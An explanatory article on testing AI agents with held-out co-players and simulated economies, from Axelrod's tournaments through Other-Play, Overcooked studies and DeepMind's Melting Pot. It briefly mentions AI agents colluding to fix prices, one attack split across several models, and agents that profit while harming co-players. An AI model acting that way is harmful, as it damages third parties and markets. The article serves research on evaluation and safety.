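# Population-level evaluation of AI agents using held-out co-players and simulated economies

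## Why an agent's score depends on who else is playing

Population-level evaluation tests AI agents among other agents. Most tests of AI systems instead give a single system a series of tasks and report the percentage it completes. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem, which stays the same whoever else is present, but less reasonable for an agent that bargains, trades, drives or draws on a shared budget. The other agents are then a large part of the task, so replacing them changes the test.

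To address this problem, researchers either score an agent's performance among partners and opponents it has never met, or simulate a whole market or society of agents and measure its outcomes. Tests with unfamiliar partners go back to the computer tournaments of 1980. Simulated markets and towns populated by language models have appeared mostly since 2024.

### The basic terms

An agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. A simple program's policy may be one line long, but nobody has written down the policy of a language agent, which is a large language model together with the code and instructions that let it act. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) treats this policy as a composition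 in which a scaffold (the code that gives the model memory, tools and a turn to act) processes each observation and the model responds to the result. Changing the scaffold therefore changes the policy, even if the model stays the same.

A co-player is any other agent in the same game or market, whether partner or opponent. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with its own training partners. Cross-play brings together agents that different people built, or that came out of separate training runs. For a two-player game with a shared reward, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compute the cross-play score of agents a and b by letting them swap seats:

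XP(a, b) = ½ [J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂)]

Here J is the pair's expected reward over a game, and the subscripts show which agent plays in which position. The key measure is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. When this gap is small, the agents do about as well with unfamiliar partners as with the ones they trained with. A large gap means they have come to rely on arbitrary conventions that formed during training.

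Held-out co-players are kept from the agent and its designers until the test. A test is zero-shot if the agent gets no training on the new situation beforehand. In zero-shot coordination, which studies partners who share one goal, the builders of separate agents may agree in advance on a general training method that is not specific to the game. They may not share the policies themselves, as Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.

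How much an agent's co-players matter depends on how well the players' goals align. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can guarantee itself a certain payoff against any opponent by playing an equilibrium strategy. Designers of such agents can therefore ignore who the opponent will be, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation. When agents share a goal, there are often many good ways to play that are incompatible with each other. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe, but only if everyone picks the same side. Most real interactions are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents can gain by working together but also at each other's expense.

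Hammond and colleagues tested the driving example in a small experiment. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 without the special training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, the figure doesn't estimate how often real vehicles would get in each other's way. But each model was following a rule that is correct somewhere, and would probably have passed a test among drivers from its own country.

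### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small model of a mixed-motive situation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

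When the same pair plays ten rounds, two possible policies are always-defect, which defects in every round, and tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its co-player's previous move. Tit for tat won the tournaments that made the game famous among people who study cooperation.

Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate in all ten rounds and earn 30 each, while two always-defect agents earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat agent plays an always-defect agent, it loses the first round 0 to 5 and both defect for the remaining nine, so the tit-for-tat agent finishes with 9 and the always-defect agent with 14.

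Which policy is better? Suppose that a share p of a large population plays tit for tat, that the rest always defect, and that each agent plays one match against a co-player drawn at random. Then the average earnings are:

- tit for tat: 30p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 21p
- always-defect: 14p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 4p

Always-defect and tit for tat earn the same when 17p = 1, so p = 1/17, or about 6%. Tit for tat earns more than always-defect above that share and less below it.

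| Share playing tit for tat | Tit for tat earns | Always-defect earns | Average over everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.63 | 10.12 | 10.11 |
| 10% | 11.10 | 10.40 | 10.47 |
| 50% | 19.50 | 12.00 | 15.75 |
| 90% | 27.90 | 13.60 | 26.47 |

The population changes between the top and bottom rows, while each policy stays the same. One tester could correctly report that tit for tat scores 27.9 and another that it scores 9.63, but a reader could not interpret either score without knowing the population.

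Match wins, worst-case scores and self-play scores are not reliable ways to rank policies. Tit for tat can never finish a match ahead of its co-player, but the political scientist Robert Axelrod stresses in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that simple reciprocity does well by drawing cooperation out of others. Worst-case scores favor always-defect, which earns at least 10 against any co-player, while tit for tat is guaranteed only 9. In self-play, tit for tat and an agent that cooperates unconditionally both score 30, but against always-defect they score 9 and 0.

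Strictly, how well tit for tat scores depends on the share of its matches played against other tit-for-tat agents, which can differ from its share of the population. Axelrod observes that cooperation can start from small clusters, so long as even a small proportion of their members' interactions are with each other. For example, if tit for tat makes up only 1% of the population but its members play a tenth of their matches among themselves, they earn 11.1 each, while always-defect earns about 10.04. The tipping point, the share of the population at which tit for tat starts to outscore always-defect, also depends on match length. With n rounds it is 1/(2n − 3), which is a third of the population for three rounds and about 0.5% for a hundred. So a result can flip even when the tester keeps the same policies and mix of agents, because the agents meet in a different pattern or for a different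 length of time.

An agent can do better than tit for tat over ten rounds by playing it for nine and defecting in the tenth. This agent earns 32 against tit for tat, where tit for tat itself earns 30, and it does no worse against always-defect. Axelrod explains that when the players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. For a tester, this means that a ranking of two policies can stop holding once a third is added.

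### Scoring the agent and measuring the population

A held-out co-player test scores the agent under test. The co-players are test conditions, like rain and darkness in a test of a car. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), who built the test suite *Melting Pot*, make this comparison and note that variation in the behaviour of others had been studied much less than variation in weather or lighting. The tester wants to know whether the agent copes with partners it could not prepare for, and would ideally try it with a wide range of them, including helpful, stubborn, exploitative and odd ones.

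In a simulated economy, the tester fills an artificial market or society with agents, lets them trade, work or share resources, and measures outcomes for the whole population rather than for any single agent. These outcomes include prices, total welfare, inequality and harm to third parties. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is an example of what such a simulation is meant to catch. Hammond and colleagues recount that the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with trading volume nearly eight times that of the same period the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. Comparing each program's profits is a poor way to detect that kind of contribution.

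The same policy can do badly on one kind of measurement and well on the other, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Average earnings across the population in the table are 10 + 3p + 17p², where p is tit for tat's share, so the average rises with every agent that switches from always-defect to tit for tat. At a share of 3%, tit for tat earns less than always-defect, 9.63 to 10.12, but the population average is 10.11, compared with 10 if there were no tit-for-tat agents. A company choosing an agent to act for it would look at individual earnings, and a regulator would look at the population average. Neither measurement can replace the other, because agents with good individual scores can still make a poor market.

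When a simulated market goes wrong, the record alone does not show which agent is responsible, or whether any single agent is, so the tester has to rerun the market with agents removed or replaced. Partner tests mostly avoid this problem. Simulated economies also involve a trade-off, described by Hammond and colleagues, between being faithful enough to predict anything and simple enough to run and analyse. They point out that a large population of the most advanced language agents would be too expensive, and suggest using smaller models tuned to behave like the large ones in a restricted domain.

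### Why tests of single models leave a gap

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* criticizes the fact that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon be interacting with each other. Its main reason is that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. An experiment in the survey illustrates this. Researchers had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, then had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite every article in different styles. GPT-3.5 answered about 96% of the questions correctly using the original articles, but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An evaluator who looked at any single rewrite might have overlooked the loss, because the damage built up over successive rewrites.

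A combination of agents can be dangerous even if each one seems safe on its own. For example, someone could split a cyberattack into steps and give each step to a different model. Hammond and colleagues conclude that tests for dangerous capabilities have to take the presence of other agents into account. They make a similar argument about alignment, by which they mean that an AI system acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. If two principals' interests diverge, their agents can each be faithful to them and still end up in a price war or deplete a shared resource.

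Better models may solve part of this problem. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that failures between agents with the same goal will become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not say the same of conflict, or of collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete, as sellers do when they fix a price. In those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with what everyone else wants, and more capable agents may pursue them more effectively. This seems right, so a rising score on cooperative games is weak evidence of how agents will behave in markets.

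The gap was arguably small in practice when the survey came out in February 2025. The survey itself acknowledges that systems of many advanced agents were still rare and mostly confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. It also acknowledges that testing many agents involves every difficulty of testing one, including contamination (test material that leaks into training) and doubts about whether the task resembles the real job. Testing many agents is harder still because nobody yet knows all the ways groups of agents cause harm, so it is unclear what to test for. Companies whose agents will interact after release may also be reluctant, for commercial reasons, to test them together beforehand.

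### What a certificate has to state

A company that wants to rely on someone else's test before it deploys an agent among its customers' agents needs a certificate, not just a score. The certificate states a property, a range of conditions, and a level of confidence.

The property being tested is what the agent or the population is supposed to do, such as earn at least a certain amount, clear the road for an ambulance, or keep prices near cost. It has to be clear whether the property belongs to the agent or the population. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) claims that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe. It demonstrates this with pairs of agents that are each safe on every possible input but unsafe together. Because such pairs exist, showing that two agents each pass a safety test does not prove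 that the pair is safe. The result does not mean that most pairs of safe agents are dangerous.

The range of conditions covers the rules of the game, the co-players, their proportions and how they are connected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in the configuration in which they will run and letting them interact over many rounds, because failures of this sort take time to build up. In one set of experiments in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, changing the order in which agents acted shifted the approval rate of a system built on a small Llama model by up to 59 percentage points. That figure may not hold for larger models, but it is a good reason to ask for the spread of results over different orderings, not only the result for the one the tester picked.

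The confidence level is needed because testers see a limited number of runs. The 31 failures in 40 driving simulations are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate of about 62% to 88%. The result of tit for tat against always-defect can be calculated exactly because both policies are fixed rules. But a language agent may act differently the next time it faces the same situation.

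Wolski and colleagues give an example with all three parts. The property they measure is the average score that separately trained agents reach together, which they estimate at 4.89, with a 95% interval from 4.61 to 5.17. They state that the estimate covers only one cooperative game, one underlying learning algorithm, and partners who all used the same method for learning to coordinate. They had first discarded 11 of their 22 versions of the training program because the resulting agents played too poorly even with their own training partners. The interval does not apply when one of the remaining agents is paired with a partner from outside that range, such as a person.

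## From strategy tournaments to tests with unfamiliar partners, 1980–2021

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980, Robert Axelrod published the results of two computer tournaments he had run for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Entrants submitted programs that chose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. For the first tournament he recruited mostly game theory experts, as he explains in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Tesfatsion (2003), in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*, counts fourteen entries. Axelrod also contributed his own program, RANDOM, which ignored its co-player's moves. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and 200 against a copy of itself. Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to even out chance, and tit for tat won.

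The entrants knew the rules but wrote their programs without seeing anyone else's, so nearly every match was against an unfamiliar strategy. Before the second tournament, Axelrod gave entrants the full results of the first. They could now write programs that would have beaten the original field, but they would face new programs by entrants who could draw on the same lessons. According to *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), tit for tat won again in a field of 62 entrants. With RANDOM added, each program played 63 matches, only one of them against its own copy.

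Winning against two different sets of opponents is better evidence than winning against one. But the co-players were whatever programs people sent in, and nobody had chosen them to cover a range of behavior, so a different set of entries could have produced a different winner. Matches of 200 rounds also favored programs that reciprocate.

Axelrod partly addressed the first of these worries with what he called an ecological analysis. He simulated further rounds with the programs from the second tournament, letting each program's share of the population grow or shrink with its score. Some programs that had done well by exploiting weak co-players declined once those co-players had died out, while tit for tat kept growing. This tested the programs against many mixtures of the same 63 strategies, but not against new ones.

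### Joining a team of strangers

Axelrod's players had partly conflicting interests. Thirty years later, *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) set a similar problem for agents that share a goal. Robots on a team usually have a common designer, who gives them a shared language and a plan agreed in advance. An ad hoc team player, such as a robot that joins a football team minutes before the match, has neither but must still be useful to teammates programmed by other people.

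Stone and colleagues proposed a procedure for deciding which of two agents is the better ad hoc team player. The tester needs a set of tasks and a pool of possible teammates, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team from the pool that can be expected to reach some minimum score on the task.
3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put the first agent in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second agent.

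The agent with the higher total is the better team player for that pool and set of tasks. Both agents fill the same gap in the same team, so an easy task or a strong team doesn't favor either. The minimum score excludes teams so bad that no newcomer could help them.

The procedure scores the team rather than the newcomer's own contribution, so an agent that scores few goals gets credit for helping its teammates score more, while a skilled agent gets no credit for individual play that hinders them. Choosing the pool of teammates is difficult. If they all come from one laboratory, the tester learns only which agent works best with that laboratory's agents.

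### How self-play scores came to be distrusted

By the late 2010s, researchers were training agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually favors those that lead to reward. The easiest way to supply co-players was self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play had produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, although these programs had never trained with a person.

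Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why this success doesn't carry over to cooperation. In one of their examples, an agent playing against a person expects to earn 3 because it assumes the person will reply as well as possible. The person makes a mistake, and the agent earns 7. In a second example, the agent and the person share a reward. The agent aims for the best joint outcome, worth 8, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1. An agent therefore benefits from an opponent's mistakes but is harmed by a partner's, particularly if it has never seen any mistakes before.

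Partners can also fail to coordinate when neither makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive a reward of 1.0 for any of nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they receive nothing.

Two agents trained together (self-play) will settle on one of the nine better levers, since that scores 1.0 every time. Which of the nine they settle on is an accident of training, so agents from different pairs (cross-play) match one time in nine and average 1/9, or about 0.11. Two agents that both pull the odd lever score 0.9, whether or not they trained together. Cross-play therefore ranks the two policies in the opposite order from self-play.

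Hedging between the two doesn't help. Suppose that each player pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. The expected reward is then

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

which is 0.9 when q = 1 and 0.11 when q = 0. Between these it dips to about 0.10, so the players do best by committing fully to the odd lever.

Other-Play is a training method that finds this solution without being given it. Self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the reward that the two halves of a policy earn together. Other-Play instead maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine equal levers but leave the odd one in place. An agent therefore gains nothing in training by preferring one of the nine, because its partner's preference is shuffled among them. Over 30 training runs, Other-Play agents earned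 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs, while self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed with partners from other runs.

The levers in Hu and colleagues' game have no names, numbers or colors, so players can't coordinate through shared associations. If the levers were numbered, two people might both pull number 1, just as friends who lose each other in New York might think of the same landmark. Hu and colleagues also assume that the agents have agreed on a training method and don't learn about each other during the game. Stone and colleagues had posed a broader problem, in which the teammates might follow any method and the newcomer could study them as they worked. Success in zero-shot coordination is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can work with arbitrary partners than the name suggests.

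### From levers to Hanabi

The same problem appears in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colors and numbers, and together score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. A pair of players can agree that "blue" means "play your newest card", but the hint will mislead anyone who doesn't know about the agreement. Hayler and colleagues have since given language agents a harsher version of the game, with one life instead of three.

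Hu and colleagues trained agents with SAD, then the leading training method for Hanabi, with and without Other-Play and with and without an auxiliary task in which the agent learns to predict which of its cards are playable. They trained twelve agents for each of the four combinations, using four network designs and three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance events of a training run, including the network's starting state.

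| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods' self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20. Anyone comparing them by self-play alone would have found them nearly identical. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a color to tell its partner to discard a particular card, and the partner took the hint as an instruction to play a different card.

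The auxiliary task alone improved cross-play more than Other-Play did, though it was meant to help agents learn the game. This is probably because it encourages them to act on what the cards show rather than on a private code. Other-Play is also limited in practice because someone must specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are simply permutations of the colors. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a broader set of equivalences, including some that are not simple relabellings.

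Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. In pairs of games with the same deck, the Other-Play bot did better in 15, worse in 3 and equally well in 2. The trial was small and tested only one bot of each kind, but such a lopsided difference is unlikely to be luck.

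### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues had already paired self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, using five kitchen layouts. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it on a dish to a counter, which earns both of them 20 points. The players must divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

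The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and split the recordings in half. They trained one model to imitate the human play in the first half, and trained an agent to work well with that model. They trained a second imitation model on the other half and held it out as a stand-in for an unfamiliar person. They compared the agent trained with the first model to agents trained by self-play and agents trained in small populations.

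Both kinds of agent trained only with other agents did very well with their own kind, but with the held-out human model they struggled to match even a simple imitator of human play. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the upper of two pots and waited for its soup while its partner filled the lower one. In another, a ring-shaped corridor, the agents relied on everyone walking in the same direction and kept bumping into a partner who didn't.

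Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in two. Averaged over the kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play). These results exclude 41 games, some because the recording was broken and others because the person seemed more interested in provoking the agent than in making soup. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), but the advantage over population training remained significant.

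For a company deploying an agent, I would put more weight on the unfiltered result, which includes these games. People who experiment with a new machine to see what it does are also unfamiliar partners, and the company will certainly meet them. The argument for removing the games is that the study was about cooperation and these players weren't cooperating.

The gap with people was also smaller than the gap with the human model. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because a person learns, after a few collisions, which way the agent keeps trying to walk and gets out of its way. The fixed model couldn't adapt like this. If they are right, testing with fixed stand-ins makes an inflexible agent look worse than it would be with people.

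### Three held-out populations for Fictitious Co-Play

Human recordings are expensive to collect. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to train an agent without them. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 self-play agents from different seeds and saved each one at three points: before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to do well with all of them. Partners from different seeds have different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and the saved versions of each partner differ in skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

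Before recruiting people, the researchers tested the agent in Overcooked with three held-out populations:

- a model trained to imitate human players, from recordings kept out of agent training
- 60 self-play agents that differed in seed, network design and amount of training
- five untrained agents that acted more or less at random, taken from the 60

Fictitious Co-Play scored highest with all three populations. Two of these results are weaker evidence that it can work with unfamiliar partners, because Strouse and colleagues produced the 60 self-play agents, which include the untrained agents, in much the same way as the training partners. The human model is the better test because it came from a different process. It should also have favored the rival agent that had trained with a similar model, but Fictitious Co-Play beat that agent too.

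To find out which kind of variety mattered, the researchers also removed the untrained and half-trained partners from training, and tried varied network designs in their place. The scores are average soups delivered in an episode:

| Test partners | Full method | Only fully trained partners | Fully trained partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 60 self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
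| Five untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Training with less skilled partners more than doubled the score with the human model. Adding more partners helped less. Increasing the number of seeds from 4 to 32 raised the score from 8.4 to 10.6, and using 128 raised it only to 10.8.

In the study with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a changing set of agents. Fictitious Co-Play again delivered the most soup, ahead of the agent trained with a human model, the agents trained together in a population, and the self-play agents (p < 0.001 for each). The version trained only with fully trained partners did much worse than the full method, as it had in simulation. Testing with held-out populations had therefore correctly identified both the best method and the reason for its success.

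But that was a fairly easy prediction, because there were only a few training methods to rank. The same method came first with all three populations, so the results with people can't show which population is the best substitute for them. Soup deliveries also didn't measure everything the participants cared about. Participants delivered about as much soup with the agent trained on a human model as with the population-trained agents, but clearly preferred the former as a partner.

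A population of agents that all try to maximize the same score can also fail to represent people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway and spoils the order. The agent had trained with partners that differed in habits and skill, but none of them preferred tomatoes.

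### When diverse co-players help

Training with more varied partners does not always make an agent better with strangers. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) tested the effect in four games in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained agents in populations of one, two, four or eight, and also sixteen in one game, then mixed agents from different populations.

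To measure diversity in a way that would work in any game, they used the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population choose different actions in the same situation. The measure ranges from 0, when all agents always act alike, to 1, when no two ever do. Larger populations were more diverse in all four games, although nobody had trained them to be. The measure is crude, since two different actions can lead to the same result.

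In Overcooked, agents from larger populations scored higher. In a grid version of Capture the Flag, where two teams of two try to steal each other's flag, their Elo rating (the rating system used in chess) rose from 751 for a population of one to 936 for two, 1,123 for eight and 1,145 for sixteen. Under the usual Elo formula, agents from a population of two would win about 74% of matches against agents from a population of one, but agents from a population of sixteen would win only about 53% against agents from a population of eight.

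Population size made no detectable difference in the other two games. One was a traffic game in which eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. The other was HarvestPatch, a mixed-motive game in which six players pick apples that stop growing back if the players strip a patch bare. McKee and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps these games have fewer arbitrary habits that could confuse a partner, or perhaps populations of up to eight didn't produce the differences that matter. In either case, agents trained in a large population still need to be tested with unfamiliar partners.

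In HarvestPatch, the researchers also varied the number of maps used in training. The highest earner was an agent trained on a single map and placed among five agents trained on 10,000. It earned more than a sixth agent trained on 10,000 maps would have earned in its place. In a mixed-motive game, an agent can score well among strangers because their behavior benefits it, so a high individual score doesn't show that the others benefit from its presence.

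### Is a different random seed unfamiliar enough?

Most cross-play tests since 2020 have used agents that come from the same code and differ only in their random seed. Zero-shot coordination has a stricter ideal, in which separate teams write their own programs from the same description of a method and their agents still work together. If agents from one program share hidden habits because of how it was written, tests between seeds will overstate how well the method works. This worry was reasonable because earlier work had found that settings such as the amount of randomness encouraged in training can change cross-play scores.

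Wolski and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with Other-Play and Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 versions of the training program by changing details that independent programmers might well handle differently, including the type and depth of the network, its starting weights, and how the learning rate changes during training. They trained each version with eight random seeds, producing 176 agents. Training one agent took up to nine hours on a graphics processor, which helps explain why so few researchers had tried it.

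Among the 11 versions kept, pairs of agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points (95% interval 4.75 to 4.94), almost the same as the 4.89 for pairs from the same version. The intervals are consistent with a real gap of a few tenths of a point, but not with a collapse like the one in Hanabi, where SAD agents fell from 24 points to under 3.

The number of seeds affected the results. In one version, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. At least one of them was in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, so a few bad runs can make a sound program look poor. Pairing every agent with every other also uses each agent several times, so the scores are not independent. To get valid intervals, Wolski and colleagues let each seed count in only one pairing per version.

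This means that shared code probably didn't inflate Other-Play's earlier cross-play scores between seeds by much, so researchers don't need to redo them all with separate programs. In Hanabi, though, Hu and colleagues had seen Other-Play's cross-play scores drop as they made the networks more complex. Also, one team wrote all 22 versions by changing known settings, while independent teams could misread the method's description in ways that no list of settings includes.

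An agent that scores well with partners trained by the same method may still score poorly with people or with agents trained differently. The self-play bot in the Hanabi trial averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in random seed, close to the 22.07 that the best Other-Play combination averaged in cross-play. The same bot averaged 9.15 with people from the board game club.

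## The Melting Pot suite of held-out populations, 2021–2022

The partner tests of 2019 to 2021 mostly used one game at a time, and each team made its own co-players, so results were hard to compare across teams. In July 2021, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind released Melting Pot, a public collection of games with ready-made co-players. It included cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games for between two and sixteen players, most often about eight.

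### Substrates, populations and scenarios

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, put the method in one line:

substrate + background population = scenario

The substrate is the world of the game without its inhabitants: the map, the objects, the rules and the rewards. The background population is the set of co-players that the tester supplies. A test runs as follows:

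1. Researchers train a population of agents in the substrate, by any method and for as long as they like. This is the focal population.
2. They stop all training.
3. The tester fills some of the player positions with focal agents and the rest with background agents, which the focal agents have never met.
4. The agents play, and the tester records the average reward of the focal agents only.

The focal agents have already trained in the substrate, so a low score in the scenario suggests trouble with the co-players rather than with an unfamiliar map. The test is zero-shot, but the agents have memory and can respond to what they see a co-player do during an episode, which usually lasts 1,000 steps. Many scenarios require agents to adapt in this way.

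Each agent sees a small image of its surroundings and isn't told the rules. The images and actions can differ between substrates, so researchers must train a new population for each one. Overall Melting Pot scores are therefore a way to compare training methods rather than finished agents, and are only indirectly useful to a company choosing an agent to deploy. A language agent could in principle play many games without retraining, but the 2021 suite had no games involving language.

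### A self-driving fleet as minority and majority

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the purpose of such a test with a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or the majority on the road. That share could change from one day to the next, for example if a competitor recalled its cars or a government banned human driving.

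In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority. This mode often tests whether they can recognize and follow local conventions. In one sixteen-player game, berries ripen faster when more of the plants are the same color. Four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve background agents that keep planting green ones. The focal agents do best by planting green despite their preference, because planting red only slows the harvest for everyone.

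In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether their way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar agents are present. For example, one aggressive background agent joins eight focal agents that have learned to divide a territory peacefully. If the focal agents have forgotten how to defend themselves, they will lose much of their territory. Some scenarios split the positions evenly between the two populations.

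In a third mode, universalization, the tester draws one agent from the focal population and fills every position with copies of it, so there are no strangers. This tests what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. It differs from ordinary self-play, where the members of a trained group can rely on each other's differences. For example, a fleet of cars might run smoothly if half always gave way and the other half never did, but not if every car were of the same kind.

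This effect can be large, as one of the 2021 results shows. In a game where players have to keep two chemical cycles running, agents trained with one algorithm averaged 237.9 in self-play and between 139 and 178 with various strangers. When copies of a single agent filled every position, they averaged 1.5, barely more than the 0.3 averaged by agents that acted at random. The agents had specialized, and no specialist could run the whole process. Because universalization needs no held-out agents, a researcher could easily make it part of training. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat it as a way to diagnose failures, not as a test of generalization.

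The other modes also discourage fixed specialization, though less strongly. The tester draws each focal player independently, so the trainers can't submit a team with roles already assigned.

### What the score counts

The main score in Melting Pot is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal agents. For a game with N players, m of them focal, it is

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all N players. Rᵢ is player i's total reward in an episode, and E[Rᵢ] is its expected value over the game's random events and the random draws of agents from the two populations. cᵢ is 1 if player i is focal and 0 if player i is a background agent, so the sum excludes background rewards.

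Suppose two focal agents join six background agents and earn 10 and 14, while the background agents average 11. The score is the focal agents' mean reward, (10 + 14)/2 = 12. Another focal pair also earns 10 and 14, but does so by stripping the shared orchard, and the background average falls to 4. The second pair also scores 12, even though the average reward across all eight players is 6 instead of 11.25.

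Leibo and colleagues propose two secondary metrics that would help to detect such harm, and suggest that the effect on background agents may indicate how the focal agents would affect people. The first metric is the background per-capita return, which in this example is 11 with the first pair of visitors and 4 with the second. The other measures how equally the background agents share their income. For n background agents with rewards r₁ to rₙ, counting any negative reward as zero, it is

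Q = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ rᵢ)

If all six background agents earn 4, then Q = 1. If two of them earn 12 and the other four earn nothing, the average is still 4 but Q falls to 1/3. Leibo and colleagues say Q is 0 when only one agent earns anything, but for six agents the formula gives 1/6. A tester needs both the average and Q, because Q stays at 1 if visitors reduce everyone's income from 11 to 4.

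In *Melting Pot 2.0*, the report on the suite's second version, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) argue against making the total reward of all players the main score, because this total is always zero in a zero-sum game and so could not rank anything there. This is a good argument against using the total across the whole suite, but it is weaker for mixed-motive games, which make up most of the suite and where a tester could report both the total and the focal score. Agapiou and colleagues also acknowledge that the focal score ignores how the focal agents divide their reward. A pair that earned 0 and 24 would also score 12.

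### How the designers made the strangers

Building a new test environment for a single agent takes about as much work as building a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues argue that tests with several agents take much less work to build, because new co-players turn an existing game into a new test, and reinforcement learning can produce the co-players.

A designer first decides how the background agents, or bots, should behave. The game software reports events, such as one player eating an apple or zapping another, and the designer can reward a bot for any of them. For example, a bot rewarded for cleaning learns to clean. The bots' task is easier than that of the focal agents, which have to learn a good policy from images and the game's true reward.

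Some behavior is too conditional for a single reward to produce, so the researchers trained a network to carry out several simple goals on command and wrote a short script that switches between them when certain events happen. They used this method in Clean Up, a seven-player game in which players earn reward by eating apples. The apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and a player has to leave the orchard to clean it. One bot cleans only if others are cleaning. Another kind alternates between 250 steps of cleaning and 250 steps of eating. The alternating bots start by cleaning in one scenario and by eating in another, which could mislead a focal agent that judges its co-players by their first moves.

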